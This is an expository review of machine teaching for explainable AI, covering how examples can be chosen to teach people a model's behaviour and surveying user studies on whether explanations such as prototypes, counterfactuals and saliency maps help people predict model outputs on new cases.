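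These two examples establish the colour of only two points, so they are enough only if the learner already assumes a single threshold. If the learner suspects that the items turn white again somewhere above 0.7, the teacher would need two more examples to locate that second boundary. A learner who puts no limit on the number of boundaries could never be sure of the rule, however many examples the teacher showed.

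The same is true of the loan model. A refusal at an income of 52 and an approval at 53 locate the cut-off for a debt of 15 only if the officer assumes that more income never hurts. A second pair at another debt gives the slope only if the officer knows that the boundary is straight. The choice of debts also matters. Suppose the two cases in each pair lie half a thousand below and half a thousand above the boundary. If the pairs are at debts of 10 and 15, the officer could still put the boundary for a debt of 30 anywhere between 71.5 and 78.5. If they are at debts of 0 and 30, any straight line that fits the four cases is within half a thousand of the boundary at every debt from 0 to 30.

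The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of examples that singles it out from all the concepts the learner considers possible. Zhu treats this as a special case of a more general problem, which is to choose the set of examples that minimises

loss + effort

The loss measures how far the learner ends up from the target, and the effort measures how much work it takes to teach with those examples. Zhu considers a learner who has trouble telling similar items apart, and sets the effort at c divided by the distance between the two examples. The best distance is then c. Closer examples would locate the threshold more exactly, but the learner would struggle to see the difference. Pairs of images that differ by an invisible perturbation fail as lessons for this reason. In another of Zhu's examples, it is sometimes best not to teach at all, because the effort outweighs the benefit.

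Zhu calls this teacher "almost omnipotent" because it knows the target, every concept the learner considers possible, and how the learner will respond to any set of examples. A lender knows its own model but has only a rough idea of how a new officer thinks. Zhu recognises that such knowledge of the learner is a strong assumption, and suggests that a teacher could estimate the learner's state by testing them.

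### Learners who know that someone chose the examples

A learner can get more from the same examples by assuming that a helpful teacher picked them. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) gives the example of teaching an upright rectangle with two points at opposite corners. A learner who assumes that a helpful teacher would show the corners can infer the whole rectangle from these two points. Without that assumption, the points show only that the rectangle is big enough to contain both, and the teacher would have to add a point just outside each of the four sides, making six examples, to rule out all larger rectangles.

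This inference goes wrong if nobody chose the examples that way. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how people teach models that divide up images, warns that the benefit can disappear when the actual teaching differs from what was assumed. Explanations of AI systems seem to carry the same risk, because the screen rarely states how the system picked the cases. An officer who sees two approved applicants, with incomes of 55 and 70, might take these as the limits of what the lender accepts, when a program had only retrieved the two nearest neighbours. A caption stating how the cases were selected would prevent this and take little effort to add.

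### The Bayesian Teaching rule

Bayesian Teaching makes the learner an explicit part of the calculation. Yang, Folke and Shafto, in *Abstraction, validation, and generalization for explainable artificial intelligence*, give the rule as

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) × P(x) ÷ Σ [P_L(Θ | x′) × P(x′)]

- Θ is the target inference, meaning what the explainee should come to believe about the model. For instance, it could be that the cut-off for a debt of 15 is an income of 52.5.
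- x is one possible explanation, such as a set of past cases with the model's outputs. The sum runs over all the candidate explanations x′.
- P_L(Θ | x) is the learner model. It gives the probability that the explainee will believe Θ after seeing x.
- P(x) is the weight an explanation has before the teacher considers its effect. It can favour explanations that are short or cheap to produce.
- P_T(x | Θ) is the probability that the teacher selects x.

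The sum only makes the probabilities add up to 1. A teacher who wants the single best explanation can ignore it and look for the x with the largest P_L(Θ | x) × P(x).

Suppose a new loan officer thinks the cut-off for a debt of 15 is equally likely to be 47.5, 52.5 or 57.5. The teacher has four candidate explanations and weights them equally.

| Explanation | Officer's belief in 52.5 afterwards | Probability that the teacher selects it |
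|---|---|---|
| Income 45, refused | 1/3 | 14% |
| Income 50, refused | 1/2 | 21% |
| Income 55, approved | 1/2 | 21% |
| Both of the last two | 1 | 43% |

The refusal at 45 teaches nothing because all three cut-offs predict it. Suppose a second officer has come from a stricter lender and has already ruled out 47.5. For this officer, the approval at 55 is enough on its own, and the refusal at 50 also teaches nothing. The loan model is the same for both officers, so even a teacher who knows everything about it needs to know something about the officer to choose which cases to show.

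Yang, Folke and Shafto argue that every method of explanation contains a learner model, even if its designers never wrote one down, and they interpret MMD-critic's choice of prototypes this way. They warn that an inaccurate learner model produces unreliable and confusing explanations. If the learner model is uncertain, always choosing the highest-scoring explanation can repeat the same mistake, so they suggest sampling explanations from P_T instead. The framework is useful because it makes designers state an assumption about the learner that they would otherwise leave hidden, but they still need a study with people to find out whether that assumption is true.

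### Testing Bayesian Teaching on people

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) ran such a study in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. Belief projection means expecting the AI to judge a case as you would. Someone who sees a barn in a photograph tends to predict that the classifier will answer "barn". This prediction is correct only when the classifier identifies the barn correctly.

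The study used a version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. On Mechanical Turk, 631 people each saw 150 photographs and guessed which of two categories "a robot" would choose. They knew the robot sometimes made mistakes, and they received no feedback. For the 50 photographs the network had classified correctly, the options were the correct category and one the network often confused with it. For the 100 it had misclassified, the options were the true category and the network's answer, for example "barn" and "flagpole".

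An explanation could include two example photographs from each category. To choose these four, Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs from each category, for a million possible sets. A learner model estimated how likely each set was to lead a person to the network's answer. "Helpful" sets had a probability above 80%. "Random" sets were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so some were misleading.

An explanation could also include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the network. To make each map, Yang and colleagues covered the image with 1,000 random masks and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the network confident in the category. They treat this as Bayesian Teaching with pixels as the examples. Some people saw the map as a colour overlay and others saw the unimportant areas blurred, but the format made no significant difference.

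Yang and colleagues varied the category names (real or generic), the examples (none, helpful or random) and the maps (none, colour or blur), which gives 18 possible conditions. They dropped the three with generic names and no examples, because people could only have guessed, and used the other 15. The main comparison was between people who saw the real names, helpful examples and maps, and people who saw only the real names.

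| Share of the network's answers predicted | No explanation (76 people) | Full explanation (66 people) | Pure belief projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% | 33% |
| Network right | 85.3% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Network wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% | 0% |

The last column shows the scores of an imaginary person who always recognises the photograph and expects the network to do the same. People without an explanation were closer to this pattern than to random guessing, which would score 50% in every row. As belief projection implies, people were better at predicting the network's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors when the categories were more familiar.

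The full explanation clearly reduced belief projection, but people who saw it still did worse than a coin toss at predicting errors. Part of the improvement came from general suspicion, because they wrongly expected an error on 21% of the photographs the network had classified correctly, compared with 15% for people without an explanation.

### What the result means for a more accurate model

The photographs in the experiment included twice as many errors as correct answers, which favours an explanation that helps mainly with errors. A simple calculation, which Yang and colleagues do not make, shows how much this matters. If the same rates applied to a model that is wrong 10% of the time, overall fidelity would be

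without explanation: 0.9 × 85.3% + 0.1 × 32.5% ≈ 80%

with explanation: 0.9 × 78.9% + 0.1 × 44.0% ≈ 75%

The explanations would make people worse at predicting the model overall. Fidelity rises by 11.4 percentage points when the model is wrong and falls by 6.4 points when it is right, so the explanations would help overall only if the model were wrong more than about 36% of the time.

The rates might not hold outside the experiment. People who knew that the model was usually right might be less suspicious, and everyday errors may be easier or harder to spot. The kinds of mistakes people make also matter, not just overall fidelity. If the model made 10 errors in 100 cases, people with the explanations would foresee about one more of those errors than people without them, and would wrongly expect about six more. That could still help a doctor, since missing an error may do far more harm than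 taking a second look. On these figures, the explanations are worthwhile if missing an error is more than five times as bad as wrongly expecting one.

### Maps did more than examples

The main comparison changed both the examples and the maps, so Yang and colleagues analysed all 15 conditions to separate their effects. The maps improved people's predictions when the network was wrong and made them worse when it was right. Showing examples had no significant effect in either case. Among people who saw examples, the helpful sets led to better predictions than the random ones when the network was right, but not when it was wrong. The rise from 32.5% to 44.0% on the network's errors therefore probably came from the maps.

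This is a disappointing result for the choice of examples, and the learner model may be part of the reason. Yang and colleagues used the same network, with the same parameters, as both the model to explain and the model of the learner. They chose it because it predicts human labels well, which is a good reason for photographs that people and the network classify alike but a weaker one for the network's mistakes. If the network mislabels a barn as a flagpole, the "helpful" examples are those that lead the same network to repeat its mistake, but a person who can see the barn has no such tendency. The results fit this account, since the learner model's estimates predicted how well people would do when the network was right (p < 0.0001) but not when it was wrong (p = 0.89).

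The examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories that the network classified correctly. Someone who can't tell a silky terrier from a Yorkshire terrier can compare the photograph with two examples of each breed. But this person is mostly learning about terriers, and predicts the network's answer well because the network is also right.

People also had trouble recognising good examples. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues asked 74 participants which of two pairs of photographs had influenced the AI more. Participants chose the helpful pair over a random one 53% of the time, and over a misleading one 64% of the time. Letting users pick the examples they like best would therefore be a poor substitute for testing what they learn from them.

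### Better models of the learner

If the learner model is the weak point, one remedy is to fit it to the person. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) first identifies concepts that the classifier uses, such as colour and shape. The user labels some images, and the system estimates how much the user relies on each concept. It then simulates the user and looks for images where the simulated user's confidence in the network's answer falls most when the user is shown what the network attends to. This draws on education research, which finds that people learn most from correcting errors they were confident about.

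Rong and colleagues compared their method with Bayesian Teaching in a study of 100 people, half using each method. After seeing 20 explanations, participants predicted the network's answers for 15 new images. For road signs, the new method improved their accuracy by 11.5% (p = 0.007). For birds, the two methods did not differ significantly overall. On the six bird images that the network got wrong, participants predicted its answer correctly 46.3% of the time with the new method and 40.3% with Bayesian Teaching.

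Rong and colleagues designed the examples for one simulated user, who could distinguish only two groups among the four classes. They then had all the participants study the classes as two groups, so that they would think like that user. For road signs, the examples helped people with this known misunderstanding, but the study doesn't show that fitting examples to individuals works. In practice a system would have to discover each person's misunderstanding, and Rong and colleagues leave open how many labels it would need from each person to do so.

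Another option is to let a language model stand in for the learner. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 language models adapted versions of five user studies and checked whether the models ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had. All the models tended to agree with people, and those from OpenAI and Qwen generally agreed most. The scores need not match for the ranking to be right, just as two inaccurate thermometers can agree about which of two rooms is warmer. The order is safe if

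difference between the model's errors on the two explanations < difference between people's average scores

In one of the original studies, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels and scored 63.6% after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% after neither. These gaps are so small that a modest error by the language model could reverse the order. Kenny and colleagues also assume that the explanations differ in kind. Two sets of example photographs differ much less than a counterfactual and a causal explanation, so a language model may be least reliable for deciding which examples to show. The model could still help discard bad sets before a study with people.

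### Simple examples and irrelevant features

Even a small set of examples can be hard to learn from if each one is complicated. The University of Bergen's *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI*, a joint project with the Valencian Research Institute for AI and two industrial partners, focuses on simple examples. Its researchers study the trade-off between how complex the examples are and how closely people's understanding matches the model after studying them, rather than the usual trade-off between how complex an explanation is and how well it matches the model.

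One experiment used a network trained on images of letters. The class depended on a logical rule about which letters were present, such as "A but not B". The letters could also be rotated or resized, but this didn't affect the class. The learner model represented people as strongly preferring simple rules, and it ranked the rules using Karnaugh maps, charts that engineers use to shorten logical formulas. People identified the rules more successfully from examples chosen using this model than from random ones.

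The researchers also studied what happens when people know in advance which features are essential. This could matter a great deal, because it reduces the number of rules a learner has to consider. Three letters, each present or absent, can be combined in 8 ways. A rule assigns one of two classes to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the learner thinks it might also matter whether the image is rotated, there are 16 combinations and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. A teacher can say in one sentence that rotation doesn't matter. Ruling it out with examples would require showing every combination of letters both upright and rotated, with the same output for both.

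The difference is smaller in practice because people prefer simple rules, and few would seriously consider most of the 65,536. Even so, a lender should probably begin by telling a new officer that the model uses only income and debt. Otherwise, the officer may look for patterns in every other detail on the application form. This advice is harder to follow for an image classifier, because its designers may not know which features it uses. Hoffmann and colleagues' bird classifier, for example, had learned to use traces of compression.

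### How people choose examples for others

The examples people choose when they teach may indicate what human learners expect. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, asked 24 adults to imagine teaching trainees to recognise species of aliens. The members of each species lay on a scale from 0 to 100, along which one creature gradually changed into another. Participants could choose one, two or three pictures to teach with.

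With one picture, people most often chose the middle of the scale (26% of trials), followed by the two ends (12.5% each). With two, they most often chose both ends, and with three, both ends and the middle. Their choices were much further apart than random ones. In the three-picture task, the distance between the two furthest pictures exceeded the random average by 34% of the scale's length.

Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with four rules, using embeddings from two image networks to measure similarity. A rule that picked the most typical members did badly, because it chose near-duplicates from the middle, such as 44, 50 and 55. A rule that only put the pictures as far apart as possible did better but was not the best. People's choices were closest to a rule that maximises

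Σ (similarity of each member of the species to the nearest chosen picture)

or to a combination of this rule and distance. The sum is high only if every member has a chosen picture that resembles it, so a second picture from the middle would add little.

People also adjust to their audience when they demonstrate an action. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), first published in 2016, models a demonstrator who favours the actions most likely to lead an observer to infer the right goal. In two experiments, people showing a task behaved broadly as the model predicted, choosing more informative paths even when simply reaching the goal would already have revealed a lot.

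The alien study is a limited guide to teaching. It didn't test whether anyone learned from the pictures, so we don't know whether the popular choices teach better than the others. Participants could choose only members of the species, which excluded near misses. The two ends of the scale show a trainee where a species stops only if the trainee assumes that the teacher picked the extremes, as with the corners of the rectangle.

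### Testing the learner along the way

All of these methods choose the examples before the lesson starts, so if the learner misunderstands an early example, the rest of the lesson may be wasted. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) follow Zhu's suggestion and test the learner during the lesson. They aim to teach people how a simulated agent behaves, including how it weighs competing penalties.

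In one task, a robot delivering a package must choose between driving through mud and going around it. The penalty for crossing mud equals the penalty for three actions. In the first demonstration, the robot takes two extra actions to avoid mud, so the learner can infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as that for two actions. In the next, the robot drives through mud instead of taking a longer detour, which sets an upper limit on the penalty. Together, the demonstrations bracket the penalty for mud, much as two examples bracket a threshold.

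The system then asks the learner to predict the robot's path in a new situation. After a wrong answer, it shows the correct path, gives another demonstration aimed at the misunderstanding, and tests the learner again. If the learner is still wrong, the system keeps testing and giving feedback until the learner succeeds. Throughout, it keeps a large set of weighted guesses about what the learner believes. Each demonstration or answer reduces the weight of guesses that conflict with it. The system uses these guesses to estimate what the learner expects, and selects demonstrations that differ from those expectations.

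Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the lesson and analyzed results from 68 people for each. One version had only demonstrations chosen in advance, another added tests and feedback, and the full version also included the extra demonstrations and repeated tests. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three. Afterwards, people predicted the agent's path in six new situations for each of two tasks. The study measured regret, which is how much worse the predicted path was than the agent's best path.

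| Lesson | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| With tests and feedback | 0.29 |
| Full version | 0.24 |

Regret was 43% lower with the full version than with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). Most of the difference came from the harder task, in which the agent has to decide whether fetching a skateboard is worth the trip. Average regret on that task was 0.33 with the full version and 0.62 with demonstrations alone. The middle version did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the study can't separate the effect of the tests from that of the extra demonstrations.

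This is stronger evidence than most of the results on choosing examples, because people had to predict behaviour in situations they had not seen, and the comparison lesson was itself carefully chosen. But the task made learning easier in two ways. Lee and colleagues told participants which features the agent cared about, so they had to learn only how much each one counted. The objects on the screen were also arbitrary shapes and colours, so people had few beliefs of their own to project onto the agent. A photograph of a barn is harder, because people don't know which features the model uses and already have beliefs about what makes something a barn.

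People given the full version rated their own understanding no higher than the other groups did (p = 0.41), so a developer who relied on such ratings would have missed the improvement.

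## Do people predict a model better on new cases after seeing such explanations?

The most direct test of a teaching explanation is to have people predict the model's outputs on new cases and measure how often they match. People's ratings of their own understanding can miss a real improvement, as they did in Lee and colleagues' trial. Developers seldom run the direct test. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any user testing.

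### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, people predict a model's output on new inputs. For example, a loan officer might predict whether the model will approve an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 15. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input and its output, then predict the output for an edited version of that input. The officer might see that the model refused an applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 15, then predict whether it would have approved the same applicant if the income had been 55.

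Both tests come from a 2017 proposal by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In their version of counterfactual simulation, people edit the input themselves to change the output, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still uses the term that way. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) instead gave people inputs that were already edited and asked them to predict the output, which is easier to do at scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this version to test explanations from language models.

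Forward simulation tests teaching more directly than counterfactual simulation does. In counterfactual simulation, people can look at the explanation of the original case while they answer, and the new case differs from the original in only a few features. So a good justification of that one decision may be enough for them to answer correctly.

### What a fair test needs

Hase and Bansal set four conditions for a simulation test, and report that no earlier study had met them all.

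The explained cases have to differ from the test cases. An officer who reads that an applicant scored 45 against a cut-off of 60 can state the model's decision on that applicant without having learned anything else. LIME explanations cause the same problem because they include an estimate of the model's output. Three earlier studies used the same cases for explanation and prediction. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study of heatmaps on time-series plots, people learn with the heatmaps but take the test without them.

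The comparison group has to see the same examples without explanations. A loan officer already learns a good deal from sixteen applications and the model's decisions on them, and if the comparison group saw nothing, all of that learning would be counted as an effect of the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* therefore reports both how often an evaluator predicts a language model's next answer and how much the explanation adds to that rate.

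The test also needs as many wrong outputs as right ones. Hase and Bansal's income classifier was right 83.5% of the time, so on a random sample of cases, someone who knew everyone's true income but nothing about the classifier could predict its output 83.5% of the time. In a balanced test, the same person would score 50%. Without balance, the belief projection that Yang and colleagues measured would be mistaken for understanding. But balancing makes errors about three times as common as in ordinary use, so an improvement in the test may be a different size in ordinary use.

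Finally, people have to answer every question, because if they could skip cases, a rule that covers a few applicants very accurately would look better than one that gives a rough idea of all of them.

### Prototypes and paths to the boundary

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person and collected 2,166 responses. All the students had taken a course in computer science or statistics and received training for the task. One set of models classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The study covered five kinds of explanation. LIME gives weights to features, and Anchor gives a short rule under which the output rarely changes. Hase and Bansal developed their own versions of Prototype and Decision Boundary for text and tables. Composite combined the other four.

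Prototype adapts the idea of ProtoPNet, but it compares the embedding z of the whole input with a set of prototype embeddings p for each class, 40 for reviews and 20 for incomes. The similarity is

similarity = e^(−‖z − p‖²)

The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings are identical, 0.37 when they are a distance of 1 apart, and 0.02 at a distance of 2. The network chooses the class of the closest prototype. Its explanation shows that prototype, the class score and up to six features that contributed most to the similarity. To measure a word's contribution, the method replaces the word's embedding with zeros and records how much the score changes. A feature such as age or occupation cannot be blank, so when the task is to predict incomes, the method compares the score with its average over the feature's plausible values.

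The Prototype network is itself a classifier, so people in that group were presumably predicting a different model than the other groups were. The Prototype network's accuracy was within two percentage points of the standard network's on both tasks.

Decision Boundary generates 10,000 random variations of the input and keeps those that the model puts in the other class. It chooses the one with the fewest edits, breaking ties by distance between embeddings. It then applies those edits to the input one at a time, always choosing the remaining edit that changes the model's scores least. The person sees the last four steps, or all of them if there are fewer, with the gap between the two class scores at each. The steps before the output flips are called semi-factuals, and the step that flips it is called a counterfactual.

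For forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the test on the same new inputs. They could not look back at the examples during either test. For counterfactual simulation, students predicted the model's output on an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of its output on the original input. Before the explanations, the average score was 69.7% in forward simulation and 63.1% in counterfactual simulation. The table shows the change in score after the explanations, in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval.

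| Explanation | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | −2.6 (± 9.6) | +9.5 (± 8.6) |
| Decision Boundary | −0.9 (± 11.9) | +2.5 (± 11.6) |
| LIME | +5.7 (± 9.1) | +5.3 (± 10.6) |
| Anchor | +0.9 (± 10.5) | +5.7 (± 7.9) |
| Composite | −2.1 (± 8.5) | +7.4 (± 9.4) |

The only significant result here is Prototype's gain in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032). When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of data instead, the only significant result was LIME's 11.3-point gain on the income data (p = 0.014).

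One review question suggests how a prototype can help. The model had rated a review positive because it mentioned a funny moment or two, although it also said that the film "pretty much sucks". The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed a few other words. Three of six people predicted correctly that the output would stay positive, and five of six did so after seeing Prototype or LIME explanations. The prototype was another review that criticised a film before calling it acceptable. The explanation marked "but" and "funny" as important, and both words were still in the edited review.

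Decision Boundary failed on a review that called a film "bittersweet". The edited version replaced this word with "teary", among other changes, and the model's output became negative. The explanation showed a different negative version, which used "sappy", and it was hard to tell whether "teary" would have the same effect. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 people were right after the explanations. The edited review also described the film as "vibrant with devoid events", a phrase unlikely to appear in a real review. Hase and Bansal accept that many of their edited reviews are unlike real ones but argue that a model's behaviour on such inputs still matters.

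They suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the case in question. Some students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time they took the forward test. If memory is the problem, prototypes might still be useful to an officer who can keep them on the desk. But the result is disappointing for teaching, because Prototype helped students with variations of a case they had just seen explained, not with new cases.

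### How much the wide intervals matter

Prototype's true effect on counterfactual simulation could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 18 points, and Decision Boundary's effect on forward simulation could be anywhere from a loss of nearly 13 points to a gain of 11. The study therefore leaves open whether Decision Boundary helps. It also doesn't establish that Prototype is better than Decision Boundary, because Prototype's 7-point lead in counterfactual simulation has a margin of error of roughly 14 points when the two intervals are combined. The intervals are wide mainly because the sample was small. There were only 39 complete or partial tests for ten combinations of data and method, so most results depend on a handful of people.

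The significant result may be due to chance. If none of the explanations had any effect, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value of 0.032 or lower about 28% of the time.

Everyone took the test twice, but no group took it the second time without explanations, so some of the change in scores could come from practice. In forward simulation, the average change across the five methods was close to zero, which suggests that practice made little difference. But in counterfactual simulation, scores rose with every method, by an average of 5 points for the four other than Prototype. Either all of these explanations help a little when they are on the screen, or people do better on a second attempt.

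The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". On the income data, Prototype had the lowest average rating of the five (4.2) and LIME had the highest (5.4). In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness, but they note that this does not prove there is no link.

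### Explanations against a plain set of examples

A larger study compared explanations with a demanding baseline that had none. For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) invented two kinds of cartoon animal that differ in the position of their legs. They trained a network on images in which colour and the shape of the body's blocks were also related to the class. The baseline group saw 50 images in a grid, sorted by how strongly the network favoured each class. A second group saw counterfactual images, in which an animal gradually changed from one class to the other. A third saw highlighted regions that were supposed to represent concepts the network used. Everyone then judged which of five attributes mattered to the network.

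Among the 192 people in the analysis, average accuracy was 80.8% with the grid, 84.5% with counterfactuals and about 32% with concepts. The difference between the grid and the counterfactuals was not significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped more people recognise that the network used colour (82%, compared with 59% of those who saw the grid), but fewer people correctly called the background irrelevant (79%, compared with 96%). The counterfactual images changed the background very slightly, and some people noticed this and concluded that the background mattered. The images came from running the classifier backwards, without a separate generator, so removing the generator does not guarantee that only relevant features change.

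The task was to identify features, which is easier than predicting outputs, so the study is indirect evidence about fidelity. It still shows how much people can learn from a grid of sorted examples alone, and any teaching explanation should have to do better than that.

*Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021) reports a clearer advantage for counterfactuals. People predicted whether a model would answer correctly on images they had not seen. They did better after seeing controlled counterfactual images than after seeing the same number of random examples. This advantage disappeared when the system automatically chose which objects to remove from an image, based on the model's own attention values. The benefit may therefore depend on human judgment that is hard to automate.

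Explanations can instead show changes that do not affect the model's output, which *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) calls "alterfactual" explanations. For the loan model, one would be "Even with ten times your savings, the model would refuse you." In a test with about 130 people in four groups, those who saw alterfactuals predicted an image classifier better than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.002) and slightly better than those who saw counterfactuals (p = 0.042). Those who saw both kinds also did better than those who saw only counterfactuals. Showing that the output stayed the same when the background changed might have corrected the mistake that Sixt and colleagues' participants made. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the features, which was measured separately, so it is unclear what the people who predicted better had learned.

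### House prices

Röber and colleagues tested ranges of counterfactuals in a trial with 236 people. The abstract describes a within-subjects design, in which each person would try every kind of explanation. But according to the methods section, each person was randomly assigned to one of four groups for the whole trial: no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, single counterfactuals or ranges of counterfactuals. The abstract may use "within-subjects" to mean that everyone completed the same three blocks of tasks.

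The AI estimated house prices from ten features, such as living area and year of construction. A numerical estimate has no decision boundary, so the counterfactuals described changes that would lower the estimate by €50,000.

In the first block, people saw 20 houses with the AI's estimate and its explanation, and estimated the true price. Those who received ranges came significantly closer than the control group, which received no explanation. Röber and colleagues treat this as evidence of understanding the model, but people could have done better by copying the AI's reasonably good estimate more closely. The abstract's claim that ranges were clearly superior to the other explanations is also too strong. The estimated effect was −0.164 for ranges and −0.123 for single counterfactuals, on a scale where lower means smaller errors. Only ranges differed significantly from no explanation, and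 the two kinds of counterfactual did not differ significantly from each other.

The second block tested how well the explanations taught people. People saw the features of 20 new houses and guessed both the true price and the AI's estimate, which let them show when they expected the AI to be wrong. After each house, they saw the true price, the AI's estimate and their group's explanation, so they could keep learning. No group was significantly better than another at predicting the AI's estimate, or at estimating the price without the AI's help.

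The failure could be partly due to the setting. Participants earned £1.50 for about 25 minutes of work, and Röber and colleagues acknowledge that the long, complicated task may have led to superficial answers. Every counterfactual described a drop of €50,000, so participants could not learn from it where the AI's estimate started. But the control group did the same task and saw the same feedback on the AI's estimates, so the explanations had a fair chance to help.

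In the third block, people chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it, for 30 houses. The group with ranges chose the AI more often than the control group when all ten features were visible. In half of the trials, three features were hidden, and every group then chose the AI most of the time, with no difference between groups. The ranges did not make people better at predicting the AI.

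### Blood alcohol

Warren and colleagues found a small positive effect. They told 127 people that an app called SafeLimit predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It used five features: units of alcohol, duration of drinking, weight, gender and whether the person had a full stomach. In a training phase, people judged 40 cases and then saw the app's answer with one of three messages:

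- **Counterfactual:** if John had drunk 3 units instead of 5, he would have been under the limit.
- **Causal:** John was over the limit because he drank 5 units.
- **Control:** John was over the limit.

They then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations, and afterwards rated their satisfaction and trust. For each scale, the table shows the total of each person's ratings, averaged over the group.

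| Message | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

These accuracies are averages over the training and test phases, although Kenny and colleagues present them as test scores. The effect of the explanations did not differ significantly between the phases, so the scores on new cases alone probably follow a similar pattern. Only the difference between counterfactuals and the control was significant (p = 0.003), at about two more correct answers in 40. Causal explanations did not differ significantly from either, although a separate trend test supported the order in the table.

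Some of the modest scores reflect the difficulty of the cases, which were all close enough to the limit that a small change in one feature would alter the result. But the questions also gave people a hint that an ordinary user would not have, by naming the feature to consider. For instance, they asked people to judge the case given the person's weight.

The app followed a standard formula for blood alcohol, and Warren and colleagues scored people against the app's answers. The study did not include cases in which the app was wrong, so it does not meet Hase and Bansal's balance condition. Someone who learned about alcohol would score as well as someone who learned about the app. The result is good evidence that counterfactuals can teach people a rule, but it gives little evidence on whether they can teach a model's mistakes.

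Whichever message they had seen, people improved between the phases on gender and stomach fullness, which have two values each, but not on weight, duration or units. A counterfactual about a number gives only one point on the boundary, and the boundary moves when the other features change, which may explain why people found numbers harder. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a doctoral thesis, reports two further experiments, with 136 and 211 people, that show the same general pattern. Counterfactuals were again only slightly better than causal explanations. An earlier study of insulin advice, by contrast, found that neither rules nor examples improved prediction.

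The ratings do not follow the same order as accuracy. People who saw causal explanations were the least satisfied and the least trusting, but they predicted the app's behavior slightly better than people who saw no explanation. If that small difference is real, a developer who used satisfaction to decide between causal explanations and no explanation would probably drop the causal explanations, even though they taught people more.

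### What people prefer

People's preference for an explanation can be much stronger than any effect it has on their predictions. *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) showed 455 people on Mechanical Turk a model's output with two explanations and asked which was better. One method, explanation by example, showed the training cases whose embeddings were closest to the new case's by cosine similarity. The others included LIME, Anchor and several kinds of heatmap. The table shows how often people chose explanation by example when it was one of the two options.

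| Type of data | Chose examples |
|---|---|
| Images | 89.6% |
| Heartbeat recordings | 84.8% |
| Spoken words | 70.9% |
| Short texts | 43.7% |

For texts, people preferred LIME 70.4% of the time. Jeyakumar and colleagues note that the nearest training texts could seem unrelated to the new text, while the words LIME coloured usually matched people's sense of what was positive or negative.

The survey did not ask participants to predict anything, so its results do not show that people learn from examples. The heartbeat result is a reason for caution. The researchers assumed that most participants could not judge the recordings, and gave them the correct label in the attention-check questions. Such participants can see that two traces look alike, but may not know which part of the trace the model uses. Matching traces are also easier to take in than a heatmap over a flat section, even though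 the heatmap may accurately show what the model relies on.

The survey by Jeyakumar and colleagues is hard to compare directly with Hase and Bansal's study. Hase and Bansal's Prototype explanations also used examples, but for predictions about reviews and incomes, and the survey left out tabular data. The survey also did not measure fidelity for the types of data on which people liked examples most.

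### Language models as participants

Tests with people are slow and expensive, which is partly why so many studies are small. The 14 language models that Kenny and colleagues used in place of people could make such tests cheaper. For each of the five user studies, they compared the models' ranking of the conditions with the human ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

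| What participants did | Average correlation | Models with a positive correlation | Models whose 95% interval was entirely above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned a rule for blood alcohol | 0.71 | 13 | 11 |
| Judged incomes with AI advice | 0.67 | 14 | 8 |
| Rated interest in a recommended film | 0.76 | 14 | 13 |
| Improved a medical model | 0.57 | 12 | 5 |
| Rated steps to take after a loan refusal | 0.51 | 14 | 14 |

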